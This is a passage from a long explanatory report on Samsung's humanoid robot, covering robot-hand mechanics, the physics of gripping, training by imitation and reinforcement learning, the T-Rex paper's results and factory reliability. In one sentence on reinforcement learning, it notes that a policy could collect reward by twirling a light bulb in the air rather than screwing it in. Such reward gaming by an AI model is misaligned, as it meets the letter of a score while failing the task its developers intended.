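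Oh's current role is the least clear. In January 2025 he was running the Future Robotics Office, which Samsung has since folded into RX. The July reports introduce Lee and the two professors but do not mention Oh. He may still be an adviser or may have left. Articles that call him the current head of Samsung's robot work are based on the old structure.

### The November promotions

Samsung promoted two of the engineers behind the humanoid on 24 November, two days before the board's visit. 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 DX 인사 키워드는 '체질전환'…로봇·AI 인재 전진 배치* that Hyung Seung-yong and Koo Dong-han had become *sangmu*, the lowest of Samsung's main executive ranks. The company had cut its executive promotions from 161 to 131 that year, so two promotions in such a small field stand out.

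Hyung earned the promotion for improving the design and control of actuators for both factory robots and humanoids. Koo's achievements were in walking, full-body control and reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error. The reports of the board's visit leave open whether the prototype has legs or wheels. Given Koo's work on walking, Samsung has evidently been developing a humanoid that walks, although it may take a different one to Las Vegas.

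A third promotion went to Mathieu Apotheker, who leads corporate development in the DX division. He became an executive vice president partly for negotiating with partners in AI and robotics. Roh had said in January that Samsung was considering further investments in robotics companies. Apotheker's promotion suggests that Samsung kept looking for such investments after RX began work, despite preferring its own technology.

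### What central control can speed up

A single leader can settle disputes that separate groups could carry on for years. If one team prefers fingers pulled by cables and another prefers motors in the joints, somebody has to choose before Samsung can order parts in quantity. Roh can also move staff and money between research and production without negotiating with another executive. Because he runs the DX division, he can set aside space in its phone and appliance factories to train the robots, even when a plant manager would rather not interrupt production.

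Roh has less authority elsewhere in the group. Samsung's chip factories belong to the DS division, which is headed by the other co-chief executive, Jun Young-hyun (Samsung, 2025). Financial News' *The Next Frontier Is Robots* (2026) expected RX to coordinate robotics at Samsung SDI, Samsung Display and Samsung Electro-Mechanics too. All three have their own managements. RX can buy from them and share plans with them, but Roh cannot order them to supply Samsung's humanoid before a better-paying customer.

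Some engineering work also can't be sped up by spending more. More money buys more robots, and ten robots working for 100 hours each will reveal about as many random faults as one robot working for 1,000, but they won't reveal a gear that wears out after 900 hours, because none has run that long. Samsung could test the gear separately at higher loads, which is quicker, but it would still need to check the result on a complete robot doing real work.

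Money could become a constraint even though Samsung as a whole is rich. *삼성전자, 사업지원실 격상 1년만에 4명 승진…전략·경영진단 인재 중용* (박, 2026) reports that the DX division is under pressure to restore its profits, and that people inside Samsung expect management reviews of low-profit businesses to become stricter in 2027. A robot unit with hardly any sales could look like an easy place to cut spending. Roh's personal involvement protects RX from that for now, but it also makes the unit dependent on one executive, whose other businesses are struggling.

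RX's internal structure may change before the show. 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 임원 승진 19% 감소…HBM·로봇·AI 인재 전진 배치* that a wider reorganisation and new job assignments would follow shortly after Samsung announced the November promotions.

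## How does a robot hand work, and what is known of Samsung's?

A robot hand is difficult to design because strong motors take up space and a hand has very little of it. The human hand has more than 20 degrees of freedom and can grip with over 400 newtons of force, about the weight of a 40 kg load, yet it weighs only around 0.4 kg. These figures come from *Antagonistic Bowden-Cable Actuation of a Lightweight Robotic Hand* (Min, Kim and Shim, 2025), a paper on a hand built for humanoids at KAIST. People can grip so hard partly because many of the muscles that move the fingers are in the forearm and pull through tendons. In a robot hand, where the designer puts the motors largely determines the hand's weight and which parts wear out first.

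### Tendons, joint motors and linkages

In a tendon drive, the motor turns a spool that winds in a cable. The cable runs along the palm side of the finger to an anchor beyond the joint, so the joint bends as the spool pulls the cable in. A cable can't push, so the finger also needs a spring or a second cable to straighten it.

Min and colleagues use two cables per motor. The motor winds in one cable as it lets out the other, and each joint is shaped so that the two changes in length match to within about 0.03 mm. Otherwise a cable would go slack or the joint would jam. The cables slide inside flexible sheaths, like bicycle brake cables, so the motors can be as far away as the robot's torso. The complete system is heavy at 1,952 g, but the hand weighs only 236 g, which leaves little weight at the end of the arm, where it would reduce what the robot can lift. The motor module weighs 690 g,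 and most of the rest is presumably cable and sheathing.

In a direct joint drive, each finger joint has its own small motor and gearbox. No cable runs between the motor and the joint, so the software can calculate the joint's position almost directly from the motor's. However, the motor at the knuckle has to lift all the motors farther along the finger, and heat doesn't escape easily from a motor enclosed in a finger. Each motor also needs wires that can bend with the finger thousands of times a day.

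A rigid linkage uses small bars instead of cables. A motor in the palm can push on the bars to bend a finger, much as a hydraulic ram pushes on bars to tip a digger's bucket. A bar can push as well as pull and barely stretches, but it takes up room and limits how far the joint can turn. To save space, designers often use one bar to bend two joints together, so the fingertip can't move separately from the rest of the finger.

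Before Samsung recruited him in 2026, Ajou University professor Kim Ui-gyeom developed a linkage hand. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Cutting Paper with Scissors and Catching Raw Eggs*, each finger can move back and forth and side to side at the knuckle, and back and forth at the middle joint. He said that fitting three independent movements into the width of a finger was hard, but that the finished hand was easy to attach to ordinary robot arms.

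| | Tendon drive | Direct joint drive | Rigid linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the fingers | Low | High | Fairly low if the motors are in the palm |
| Friction | High, and changes as the cable bends | Mostly in the gears | In the gears and the pins between bars |
| Wear | Cables stretch and fray | Gears wear, motors overheat | Pins loosen, so the finger wobbles |
| Control | Difficult | Easiest | Predictable, but some joints may move together |
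| Repair | Replace the cable and reset its tension | Replace a joint or a whole finger | Replace worn pins or bars, often by taking the hand apart |

According to Nam, the main trade-offs are that tendons keep the fingers light but their cables wear, while joint motors allow precise control but add weight and heat. The other entries follow from the mechanics, and a good design can reduce most of the problems.

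Some hands mix these approaches. CasiaHand, a research hand that Min and colleagues compare with their own, pulls its tendons with seven motors in the palm. It weighs 890 g, nearly four times as much as the KAIST hand, and its fingertips press with slightly less force (16 N against 18 N). Motors in the palm can also make the hand longer. With a longer hand, the arm has to swing farther to turn an object, which is awkward in a tight space such as the inside of a car.

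### Gearing and the force at a fingertip

Suppose a fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle has to press with 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water. The torque at the knuckle is 10 N × 0.08 m = 0.8 N m. With a 100:1 gearbox, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint and in theory needs only a hundredth of the torque. If the gears are 70% efficient, the motor has to supply

0.8 N m ÷ (100 × 0.7) ≈ 0.011 N m,

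or 11 mN m. That is still a lot for a motor slim enough to fit inside a finger. A higher gear ratio would reduce the torque the motor needs, but the motor would have to spin faster. Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand*, a page on the carmaker's own robot hand, gives a maximum joint speed of 180 degrees a second. A motor with 100:1 gearing would have to run at 3,000 revolutions per minute to match that, and one with 300:1 gearing at 9,000.

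High gearing also makes the finger harder to move from outside. Engineers call a joint backdrivable if an outside push can move it and turn the motor backward. Gearing of 100:1 multiplies the motor's friction by 100 at the joint. If that friction is 1 mN m, the joint resists with 0.1 N m, so a person has to press on the fingertip with 1.25 N to move it, even if the gears are frictionless. The same gearing multiplies the motor's inertia (its resistance to changes in speed) by 100 × 100 = 10,000. If a finger like this hits the edge of a table, the gears take much of the impact.

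Honda deals with such collisions partly through software. If a finger hits an obstacle at 1.23 m/s, the control system detects the impact and switches to a mode that absorbs the force.

The drawback of backdrivability is that a joint needs a constant current to hold a heavy tool, while a joint that outside forces cannot move needs none. The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of the current, so gripping twice as hard produces about four times the heat. This may be why Honda gives a time limit of 150 seconds for its maximum fingertip force of 50 N.

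Tendons have a different problem, which is that the cable carries a much larger force than the fingertip exerts. A cable that passes 1 cm from the centre of the knuckle needs a tension of 80 N to produce the 0.8 N m in the example. The KAIST hand has steel wires 0.75 mm thick at roughly that distance.

The cable also loses force wherever it rubs against a bend in its path. The standard formula for a rope wrapped around a post gives the tension that reaches the finger:

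finger tension = motor tension × e^(−μθ)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how strongly two surfaces grip each other, and θ is the total angle of the bends in radians. With a low μ of 0.1 and bends that add up to half a turn, a motor pulling with 100 N delivers 73 N to the finger. When the motor relaxes, friction acts in the opposite direction, and the tension at the finger stays at 73 N until the motor's pull has fallen to about 53 N. Software therefore can't calculate exactly how hard the finger is pressing from the motor's pull alone.

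If the cables run past the elbow, the loss also changes each time the arm bends. Min and colleagues fitted guides along the cables to prevent sharp bends, which increase friction and shorten the cables' life.

### How the hand feels an object

Tactile sensing can partly make up for this uncertainty, because it measures force where the finger meets the object. Each fingertip of Honda's hand has a sensor that measures pushes in three directions and twists about three axes. The fingers and palm also have a total of 288 touch-sensing channels. SharpaWave, a hand from the Singapore company Sharpa, has a tiny camera and more than 1,000 touch-sensing points in each fingertip, according to 박.

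These sensors are especially useful for detecting slip. An object slides when the sideways force on it exceeds the finger's pressing force multiplied by the coefficient of friction, μ. If μ is 0.5 and the finger presses with 5 N, the grip can resist a sideways force of up to 2.5 N. A robot rarely has an exact value for μ in advance, since dust or moisture can change it. It can squeeze hard to prevent slipping and risk breaking the object, or it can start gently and tighten its grip when the sensors first detect slip.

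The surface of the finger matters too. Min and colleagues stuck rubber tape on their robot hand because the printed plastic was too slippery. Tesla gave the hand of its humanoid, Optimus, a soft protective layer that still lets the touch sensors work, according to The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors*.

### Screwing in a light bulb

The light bulb that Samsung's robot may screw in at CES is a good test of all this. Suppose two fingers hold the bulb from opposite sides, each pressing with 5 N at 3 cm from the bulb's axis, and μ is again 0.5. Each finger can then push sideways with 2.5 N before it slips, so together they can turn the bulb with

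2 × 2.5 N × 0.03 m = 0.15 N m.

With the finger and gearing from the earlier example, the motor must supply about 6 mN m for each 5 N press. A stiffer socket that takes 0.2 N m would require nearly 7 N from each finger. If dust on the glass also lowered μ to 0.3, each finger would have to press with 11 N.

The robot also needs some of this friction to push the bulb into the socket. If it pushes with 3 N, each finger uses 1.5 N of its 2.5 N of friction this way. Because the pushing and turning forces are at right angles, 2 N per finger remains for turning (√(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2), and the available torque falls to 0.12 N m. Two fingertips also let the bulb tilt about the line between them, so a third finger helps even when two are strong enough.

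Tilting matters most at the start of the thread. An ordinary American bulb has a base about 26 mm wide and moves in about 3.6 mm per turn. A tilt of 4 degrees raises one edge by about 1.8 mm, half the distance between threads, and the thread may then catch in the wrong groove. People often avoid this by turning the bulb backward until they feel it drop slightly, then turning it forward. A robot could do the same if its sensors can detect the drop.

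Three full turns move the bulb in by about 11 mm, and the hand has to follow it. If the wrist makes half a turn at a time, the job takes six strokes and five changes of grip. If only the fingers turn the bulb, each stroke might cover just 60 degrees, so the job would take 18 strokes. Early on, the robot has to keep the bulb straight with some fingers while it moves the others. Once the thread has caught, the socket supports the bulb and the hand can let go completely.

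The last difficulty is stopping when the base reaches the electrical contact at the bottom of the socket, because turning further could damage the bulb. The resistance rises at that point. A light grip gives some protection, because in the example the fingers slip once the resistance exceeds 0.15 N m.

### What the reports say about Samsung's hand

The Korea Daily reports that Samsung has put 20 motors in each hand, or 40 in total. That is four per finger, counting the thumb, so the hand could move most of its joints independently. If each motor weighed 15 g, the motors in one hand would weigh 300 g without a frame, skin or sensors, which is three quarters of the weight of a human hand. The article also describes the 40 motors as spread across both upper limbs, so some may be in the forearms.

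Reports also repeatedly link the hand to Samsung's folding phones. According to Kim (2026), in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*, the hand uses precision machining and assembly methods that the company developed while mass-producing hinges for those phones. This is plausible, since a company that makes millions of tiny hinges has experience in limiting play (looseness between parts). That experience would be useful because half a degree of play in a knuckle can move a fingertip 8 cm away by 0.7 mm, which is too much for placing small phone components.

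Some English-language articles overstate this claim. Mehta (2026), in *Samsung’s first humanoid robot could get a (literal) hand*, describes a "mechanism" already proven in making foldable phones, and The Korea Daily describes Samsung adapting hinge technology for the robot's joints. A phone hinge needs enough friction to stay where the user leaves it, but a finger joint should turn as freely as possible. Samsung is therefore more likely to have reused its manufacturing methods than the hinge itself.

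How the motors move the fingers is less clear. Money Today described tendons in August, but 박 described a drive unit at each joint in November. Kim's article, published the same day as 박's, supports 박's account, but the two articles share so many details that they probably rely on the same source.

On 19 November, a week before the board saw the robot, Nam wrote that the RX unit was reportedly focusing on tendons. Samsung is unlikely to have replaced the hand in a week, but it may have switched from tendons to joint motors earlier in the autumn if Nam's information was out of date.

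In the patent application that Nam describes, each motor drives a finger through pulleys that coordinate several joints. A hand like that would need far fewer than 20 motors, so it is probably different from the one The Korea Daily describes.

A simpler explanation is that Samsung has two hand designs, because the compact and human-sized robots in The Korea Herald's report may well need different fingers. Samsung could also use linkages in later versions, since Kim Ui-gyeom has experience with them.

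Both accounts could be true of the same hand. The Korean word 박 uses, 구동부, means "drive unit" and doesn't specify where the motor is. If every joint had its own cable and its own motor in the palm or forearm, a reporter could reasonably describe the drive as connected directly to each joint. Kim's English text uses "actuators", but it is a machine translation. A sudden redesign seems the least likely explanation.

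Visitors to CES may be able to tell how the fingers are driven by looking at the robot. Bulky forearms would suggest tendons, and thick fingers motors at the joints. Visitors won't be able to see how hard the fingertips press or how many grips the hand can make before it fails. None of these reports gives either figure or mentions touch sensors in the hand.

### How rival hands compare

According to *The forearm is the new hand*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that putting the motors inside the hands of Tesla's Optimus robot made them giant and odd-looking. In 2024 Tesla showed a hand with all its motors in the forearm. The hand has 22 degrees of freedom, twice as many as the previous version, and the forearm has three more.

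According to TeslaMagz, a fan site, a later Tesla patent application also puts 25 actuators in each forearm, with three cables for every finger. But another Tesla application, covered in Nebula's *Tesla patents robotic hand using cables to move fingers*, puts the motor in the palm, as Samsung's hand does.

Nam writes that, among other makers, Boston Dynamics puts motors at the joints and 1X uses tendons. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, is working on better touch sensing and manipulation, according to 박.

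| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Not reported | 20 motors | The Korea Daily |
| Tesla Optimus (2024) | 22 | 3 more in the forearm | The Decoder |
| Honda | 16 | 50 N at the fingertip, over 450,000 test cycles | Honda |
| SharpaWave | 22 | Over 1,000 touch-sensing points per fingertip | 박 |
| KAIST research hand | 20 | 15 motors, 18 N at the fingertip | Min and colleagues |

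More degrees of freedom don't by themselves make a hand more skilful. Honda's hand has the fewest in the table, but the company shows it threading a needle, tightening a small screw and cutting with scissors. These are Honda's own demonstrations, and the company doesn't say how often the hand fails.

Durability may be a bigger problem than dexterity. According to 时代周报's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026), the hands on Tesla's robots lasted only six weeks when the robots trained to sort parcels, and each hand cost more than $6,000. Including other parts that wear out, replacements came to nearly $100,000 per robot per year. The Chinese newspaper took these figures from 晚点 (LatePost), but they are roughly consistent, since replacing both hands every six weeks would take about 17 hands a year and cost about $104,000. The figures predate Tesla's newest robot, Optimus V3, whose hands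 may last longer.

The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September that Tesla had raised production about tenfold but that its robots' hands were still causing problems on the production lines. Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, puts Tesla's target at 20,000 robots a week, which would require 40,000 working hands. In October, Musk said the first customer deliveries would come in late 2027 and cited the hands, durability and AI as reasons (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). On 3 December he reminded shareholders that a robot, unlike a person, cannot repair itself.

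Honda's test suggests a longer lifespan. The humanoid at SAIC-GM Powertrain handles about 1,000 battery cells per shift. If each cell takes one grip, Honda's 450,000 cycles equal 450 shifts, or about a year and a half at one shift a day and 300 working days a year. The hand completed those cycles, so it may last longer. But only 24,000 of them involved lifting a 5 kg weight, which equals 24 shifts of heavy work at the same rate.

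## How does a robot learn to use its hands?

According to Kim, Samsung's humanoid learns by imitating human movements and by practising repeatedly in virtual environments. Engineers call the first method imitation learning, and the second is usually a form of reinforcement learning. 박, writing about the same board visit, reports Samsung's use of these methods as hearsay. Neither writer specifies which skills Samsung taught with which method.

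Both articles mention the methods to explain why the robot moves naturally, so they may be describing its body more than its hands. Engineers commonly train humanoids by recording a person walking or reaching, then rewarding a simulated robot for following the recording without falling over. This teaches the robot balance and posture, but not how to use its fingers to start threading a bolt.

### Copying a person

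A policy is the program that chooses a robot's next movement from its sensor readings. To train one by imitation, engineers first need recordings of the task. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made theirs by teleoperation, with an operator controlling the robot through gloves that measured the fingers and trackers that measured the wrists. Software converted each pose into joint angles for the robot's hand, which had different proportions from the operator's. Thirty times a second, the system stored the images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, the forces on its fingertips and the movement the operator commanded. A 30-second demonstration therefore gives about 900 examples of what the robot sensed and what it should do next.

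A neural network then learns to predict the command from the sensor readings. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network to reduce

error = average of (predicted movement − demonstrated movement)².

This works well as long as the robot stays in situations that resemble the recordings. Suppose it brings the light bulb to the socket 2 mm too far left. The camera image now differs slightly from those in the recordings, so the next prediction is a little worse, which moves the bulb further off course. A person would notice and correct the mistake, but skilled operators seldom make it, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

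Even small risks of error build up over a task, as a rough calculation shows. The T-Rex model plans 16 steps at a time, so at 30 steps a second it makes about 56 plans in a 30-second task. If each plan has a 1% chance of a mistake the robot can't recover from, the chance of finishing is 0.99⁵⁶, or about 57%. For a task twice as long, it is about 32%. Cutting the risk per plan to 0.1% raises the chance of finishing the 30-second task to about 95%.

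Operators can reduce the problem by starting some demonstrations from bad positions, or by letting the policy run and taking over when it goes wrong. Both methods add examples of recovery to the training data. Niu and colleagues blame this weakness of imitation for one of their robot's failures, in which it picked up an egg without cracking it but then missed the egg's place in the tray.

### Practising in simulation

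In reinforcement learning, nobody shows the robot what to do. The engineers write a reward, which is a formula that scores the result, and the policy tries different movements to find out which ones score well. For the light bulb, the reward might be one point for each degree the bulb turns, minus 100 points for dropping it and a few points for squeezing too hard. Training aims to maximise the total over the whole attempt,

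total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99, which makes early rewards count for more. When an attempt scores better than expected, the training program makes the movements in it more likely.

The policy optimises the reward as the engineers wrote it, which may differ from what they meant. A robot could collect points under the reward above by twirling the bulb in the air, because the formula doesn't include the socket.

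A robot that is still learning also drops a lot of bulbs and strains its fingers, so most of the practice happens in simulation. A computer running 4,000 simulated hands at normal speed can gather as much practice in an hour as one real hand would in five and a half months without a break.

The simulated hand never quite matches the real one, however, so engineers vary the simulation at random. In one copy the bulb is heavier, in another the glass is more slippery, and in a third the motors respond late. A policy that succeeds in all of them is more likely to work on the real hand, whose exact properties nobody knows. The drawback is that it grips most bulbs more tightly than necessary, because the same grip has to work on the most slippery glass.

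In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. A separate program worked out the solution. The real hand could solve the cube, but it succeeded only about one time in five on the hardest scrambles.

Contact is the hardest part to simulate. A simulator advances in small time steps, and a finger's force can go from zero to several newtons within one step. Suppose each step is 2 milliseconds, the finger moves at 0.2 m/s, and its rubber tip resists with 10 N for each millimetre of compression. In one step the finger may sink 0.4 mm into the glass, and the simulated force rises to 4 N, most of the 5 N with which each finger held the bulb in the earlier example. Smaller steps are more accurate but take longer to compute.

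Friction adds a second difficulty, because a grip either holds or slips. If a simulator sets the coefficient of friction slightly too high, its grip will hold where the real bulb slips. In a screw thread, many small surfaces touch at once, and a little dirt can change which of them carry the load. Simulation has helped more with walking than with using hands, partly because feet mostly touch flat floors.

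Samsung may also be working on a different kind of simulator. In August, a Chinese report drawing on the Korean press quoted an unnamed person in the robot industry as saying that the company was developing world models, neural networks that learn from video to predict what will happen next. A robot can use one to try out an action before it moves. Engineers don't have to write down the laws of friction for a world model, but ordinary video doesn't show how hard a finger presses, so the model has to estimate the forces.

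The two training methods complement each other. Demonstrations give the robot a reasonable first attempt, which spares it millions of random ones, and reinforcement learning can then improve on the operator's performance. Niu and colleagues suggest combining them as a next step for long tasks with tight tolerances, which are hard to demonstrate by teleoperation. If Samsung uses both methods for the hands, its plan is sensible but common among developers.

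### From a sentence to a finger movement

A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes an instruction in words as well as camera images. Developers usually start with a network already trained to relate pictures to text, so it has some information about what a light bulb looks like before it controls a robot. They then train it to output movements.

At each step, the T-Rex model outputs 62 numbers. Of these, 44 set the angles of the finger joints in two hands, and the other 18 move the wrists. The model starts from random values and refines them in ten rounds, using a technique called flow matching.

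For example, an operator might bend one finger joint to 30 degrees in the demonstration, while the random starting value is 80. During training, the network is given mixtures of the two values and learns to predict the change from the random value to the demonstrated one, here a decrease of 50 degrees. When the robot runs, each round applies a tenth of the predicted change, so the value falls from 80 to 50 after six rounds and reaches 30 after ten.

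The random start helps when a task has several good solutions. If half the operators reached around a cup from the left and half from the right, a network trained to minimise the average error might aim for the middle and knock the cup over. With flow matching, different starting values can lead to different solutions, and the robot follows one of them.

The first six rounds use the cameras and the instruction. They take a lot of computing, so the model runs them once for every 16 steps of movement. A smaller network that receives the fingertip readings runs the last four rounds. If it calculates that the finger should bend to 34 degrees instead of 30, it lowers the value from 50 to 34 in four rounds of 4 degrees each. It repeats these four rounds after every four steps of movement. At 30 steps a second, the camera-based plan lasts about half a second, and touch can correct it roughly every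 0.13 seconds.

For each fingertip, the small network receives the last 16 force readings and a map of how the soft surface has deformed. It uses several readings because a slip shows up as a change in force, which a single reading can't reveal.

### What happened with the light bulb

Twenty of T-Rex's 34 authors work at the University of California, Berkeley, including all three who share first authorship. One is at Panasonic, and Nvidia contributed a larger group. Stanford University, La Sapienza University in Rome and the company ItalAI also took part. The Korea Daily, which correctly reported T-Rex's low light-bulb score, credits the work only to Nvidia and Panasonic and says they presented it at CoRL, the Conference on Robot Learning.

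The team used a Vega-1, a wheeled robot with two arms made by Dexmate, and kept its wheels, torso and head still. It had two SharpaWave hands, the model with a camera in each fingertip. Training had three stages:

- 22,889 hours of video filmed from the viewpoint of people using their hands, without any touch data
- 100 hours of teleoperation with touch, covering 207 household objects and 22 basic movements such as pressing, sliding and wiping
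- about 100 demonstrations of each test task.

Niu and colleagues then ran 12 tasks 16 times each, with the objects in a different position every time. They also trained several earlier systems on the same demonstrations and tested them on the same robot. Scores are out of 100.

| System | Learned beforehand from | Uses touch | Average of 12 tasks | Light bulb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Rex (2026) | Human video, then robot data with touch | Yes | 65 | 35 |
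| EgoScale (2026) | Human video | No | 35 | 18 |
| π0.5 (2025) | Mostly robot data | No | 17 | 11 |
| π0.5 with force readings added | Mostly robot data | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| ViTacFormer (2025) | Nothing | Yes | 3 | 1 |

T-Rex did best at turning a page (96) and separating one plastic cup from a stack (78). It scored 75 for moving an egg and 47 for opening a padlock with a key, and it did worst on the light bulb task.

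The paper calls these figures success rates, but they include partial credit. For the light bulb, the robot got 10 points for picking the bulb up with its left hand, 20 for passing it to the right, 10 for steadying the socket, 40 for lining the bulb up and engaging the thread, and 20 for screwing it in until it lit. A robot that completed only the first three steps every time would score 40, more than T-Rex's 35. T-Rex's score is an average over 16 attempts, which makes 560 points in total, so at most five attempts can have been perfect, and possibly none were.

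In the failure the paper describes, the right hand knocked the bulb against the base before the robot could insert it. The team blames poor visual alignment and movements that were too fast. Better finger control would not have helped, since the robot hadn't yet started to turn the bulb.

Samsung's demonstration could be easier or harder than this test. If the socket is fixed to a table and someone puts the bulb in the robot's hand, the robot skips the steps worth 40 of the 100 points.

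The researchers also retrained their system without touch and tested it on six of the tasks. The average score fell from 65 to 42, and the light-bulb score fell from 35 to 20. If they again made 16 attempts, the light-bulb drop equals only about two and a half perfect attempts, which could be luck. But scores fell in all six tasks, so the evidence that touch helps overall is fairly convincing.

Touch sensors don't always help, though. When the team simply added force readings to the inputs of π0.5, the model's average dropped from 17 to 6. The model had already learned a great deal without touch, and about 100 demonstrations per task were apparently too few for it to learn how to use the new readings.

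### The data factory at Gumi

Samsung needs its own recordings, because demonstrations made with another company's hand fit its robot only roughly. When it announced the RX unit in July, it called data a key competitive advantage in robotics. According to Lee, the data factory in Gumi will collect and analyse data from real industrial environments so that Samsung can put robots to work quickly. Lee also said the factory's staff will work with the researchers in Seoul. Financial News (2026) places the data factory at the smartphone plant.

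The reports are vague about what the factory will record. Money Today calls it "work data", and the Chinese report from August says Samsung would combine process data from the existing production lines into a system that helps robots learn. Process data normally means machine settings, timings, test results and the like. A robot could use it to learn which part comes next and whether the finished phone works, but not how to move its fingers. For that, Samsung would have to film workers' hands, have people operate robots remotely or let robots practise on real parts. It may well plan to do all three, since a data factory is usually a place where people and robots repeat tasks.

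Samsung was still building the site in late November, according to 박. None of these reports gives its size, opening date, number of robots or expected hours of data, and none mentions touch.

The data factory is easy to confuse with the 60-megawatt AI data centre that Samsung SDS, the group's IT company, is also building in Gumi. Construction began on 2 November on a site of about 46,000 square metres (최, 2026, *삼성, 영남권 60조원 투자 첫발…구미 60㎿ AI 데이터센터 착공*). The data centre's computers could train Samsung's models on recordings from the data factory, but they can't produce the recordings.

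LG has given far more detail about its own data factory, which is in Umyeon-dong, the same Seoul neighbourhood as Samsung's robot researchers. *LG전자, '로봇 두뇌' 키우는 데이터팩토리 본격 가동⋯내년 50만시간 확보* (황, 2026) describes a building with 10,000 square metres of floor space, where robots repeat tasks in mock homes and in a copy of LG's washing machine plant in Tennessee. They carry, stack and assemble parts while the system records video and movements. LG wants several hundred robots there by the end of 2026.

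LG aims to have 100,000 hours of data by then and about 500,000 hours by the end of 2027. Both totals include simulated data, which LG makes with Nvidia software by changing the positions of objects and other conditions in real recordings. An hour of simulated data is cheaper to produce than an hour of real recordings, but it may teach the robot less about contact because contact is hard to simulate.

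Some data will also be public. LG plans to open its factory to start-ups and universities, produce 60,000 hours of movement data with them and release it free of charge, according to *"로봇 상용화 지원사격"…LG전자 6만시간 개방·정부 전주기 전략 시동* (안, 2026). In Daejeon, the science ministry and two state research institutes opened another data factory in November, where people control humanoids remotely, Seoul Shinmun reported. Samsung could perhaps use such recordings for general skills, such as recognising and reaching for objects, but it would still need recordings from its own hand for precise finger movements.

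### Will more data be enough?

The argument for collecting this much data comes from language models, which improved steadily as developers trained them on more text. Robots may follow the same pattern. According to Niu and colleagues, the EgoScale project found that forecasts of human hand movements improved predictably with more video. Their own results also support the idea. Without the first two stages of training, T-Rex averaged 18 on the six tasks. The 100 hours of robot data raised that to 34, the human video alone raised it to 45, and the two together raised it to 65. Video is also cheap to collect because a person wearing a head camera can record a full day's work without a robot.

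In his essay on humanoids, Rodney Brooks says he thinks this approach collects the wrong data. A film shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether something is starting to slip. He notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In an experiment he cites, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, although they could see and had lit matches all their life.

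Brooks also rejects the comparison with language. Engineers spent decades learning to record speech and images in a form that preserves what people notice in them, and neural networks benefited from that work. Nobody has an equivalent of the microphone or camera for touch, and more film would not fix this because film does not record touch.

Teleoperation has a similar gap. The robot's fingertips can record force, but the operator often can't feel it. Niu and colleagues say only that their gloves measure the operator's fingers, so the operator presumably judged each grip by eye. The robot learned from those demonstrations, which may help explain why it squeezed out too much toothpaste, another of its failures.

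T-Rex is a partial reply to Brooks. Its model learned from 229 hours of video without touch for every hour of robot data with touch, and the touch data still improved it a lot. If that holds for other robots, companies don't need to record touch in all their data. They can use cheap video to teach a robot what people do with objects, then add a much smaller amount of touch data to teach it how those objects feel.

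The same experiment also supports Brooks, because the robot's score fell by about a third without touch. Even with touch, it did poorly on the light bulb and the padlock, where small position errors matter most. Its developers attribute part of this to the sensors, which distort, differ from one unit to the next and don't cover the palm. Each of Sharpa's fingertips has about as many sensing points as Brooks's count of receptors in a human fingertip, but people also feel vibration, stretching of the skin and contact along the whole hand.

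A third view is that variety matters more than hours. Niu and colleagues found that their 100 hours of mixed objects and movements prepared the robot better for new tasks than 100 hours of recordings from just 11 tasks. This could be a problem for a data factory inside a phone plant, where workers repeat a few precise movements thousands of times a day. Samsung could get a robot that is good at those movements but has to learn almost from scratch when the next phone has a different connector.

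For its first factory jobs, Samsung may be content with a robot that fits one part reliably. Such a robot is useful, and the company controls the part, the lighting and the workbench. The recordings from Gumi will be most useful if they include forces at the fingertips, which depends on whether Samsung has put touch sensors in the hand. Finding out later that the sensors were needed would be expensive, because Samsung can't add touch data to existing recordings.

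## How reliable must it be, and what can a trade-show demonstration prove?

Kris Hauser of Samsung's RX unit said in September 2026 that factory owners would laugh at a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, and that it has to succeed 99.99% of the time before they put it on a production line. The Reuters story about the board's visit, which AsiaOne carried, doesn't give the occasion for the remark or specify a task. The figure is still a fair standard for Samsung's robot, since Hauser is one of the people developing it.

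A robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails 100 times as often as one that succeeds 99.99% of the time. A robot that fits one part every 30 seconds makes 960 attempts in an eight-hour shift.

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average working time between failures | Chance of a shift with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48 | 10 minutes | Practically zero |
| 99% | 9.6 | 50 minutes | About 1 in 15,500 |
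| 99.9% | About 1 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 38% |
| 99.99% | About 0.1 | 83 hours 20 minutes | 91% |

At 99%, somebody has to go over to the robot about ten times a shift. At 99.99%, it happens about once in ten shifts.

Even a 99.99% success rate may not be enough for a large fleet. Bae Soon-min, who runs the robot business team at the IT company Samsung SDS, said in September that operating one robot is relatively easy but keeping 100 running around the clock is hard (Shin (2026), in *To Operate 100 Robots Simultaneously… Samsung SDS Identifies ‘Six Conditions’*). At one task every 30 seconds, 100 robots make 288,000 attempts a day. If 99.99% succeed, the factory still has about 29 failures a day, or one every 50 minutes, which is as many as a single robot with a 99% success rate would have.

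The risk of failure also adds up over the steps of a job, as it does over a robot's successive plans. A robot that completes each step 99% of the time will complete a ten-step job only 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. To complete the whole job 99.99% of the time, it can fail each step only about once in 100,000 attempts.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they often aren't. A smudged camera or a worn fingertip affects many steps, so failures tend to come in runs. The average success rate is then a little higher than the formula suggests, and a run of failures is easier to trace to its cause, but the factory may lose an hour of work at a time.

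### How many attempts would prove it?

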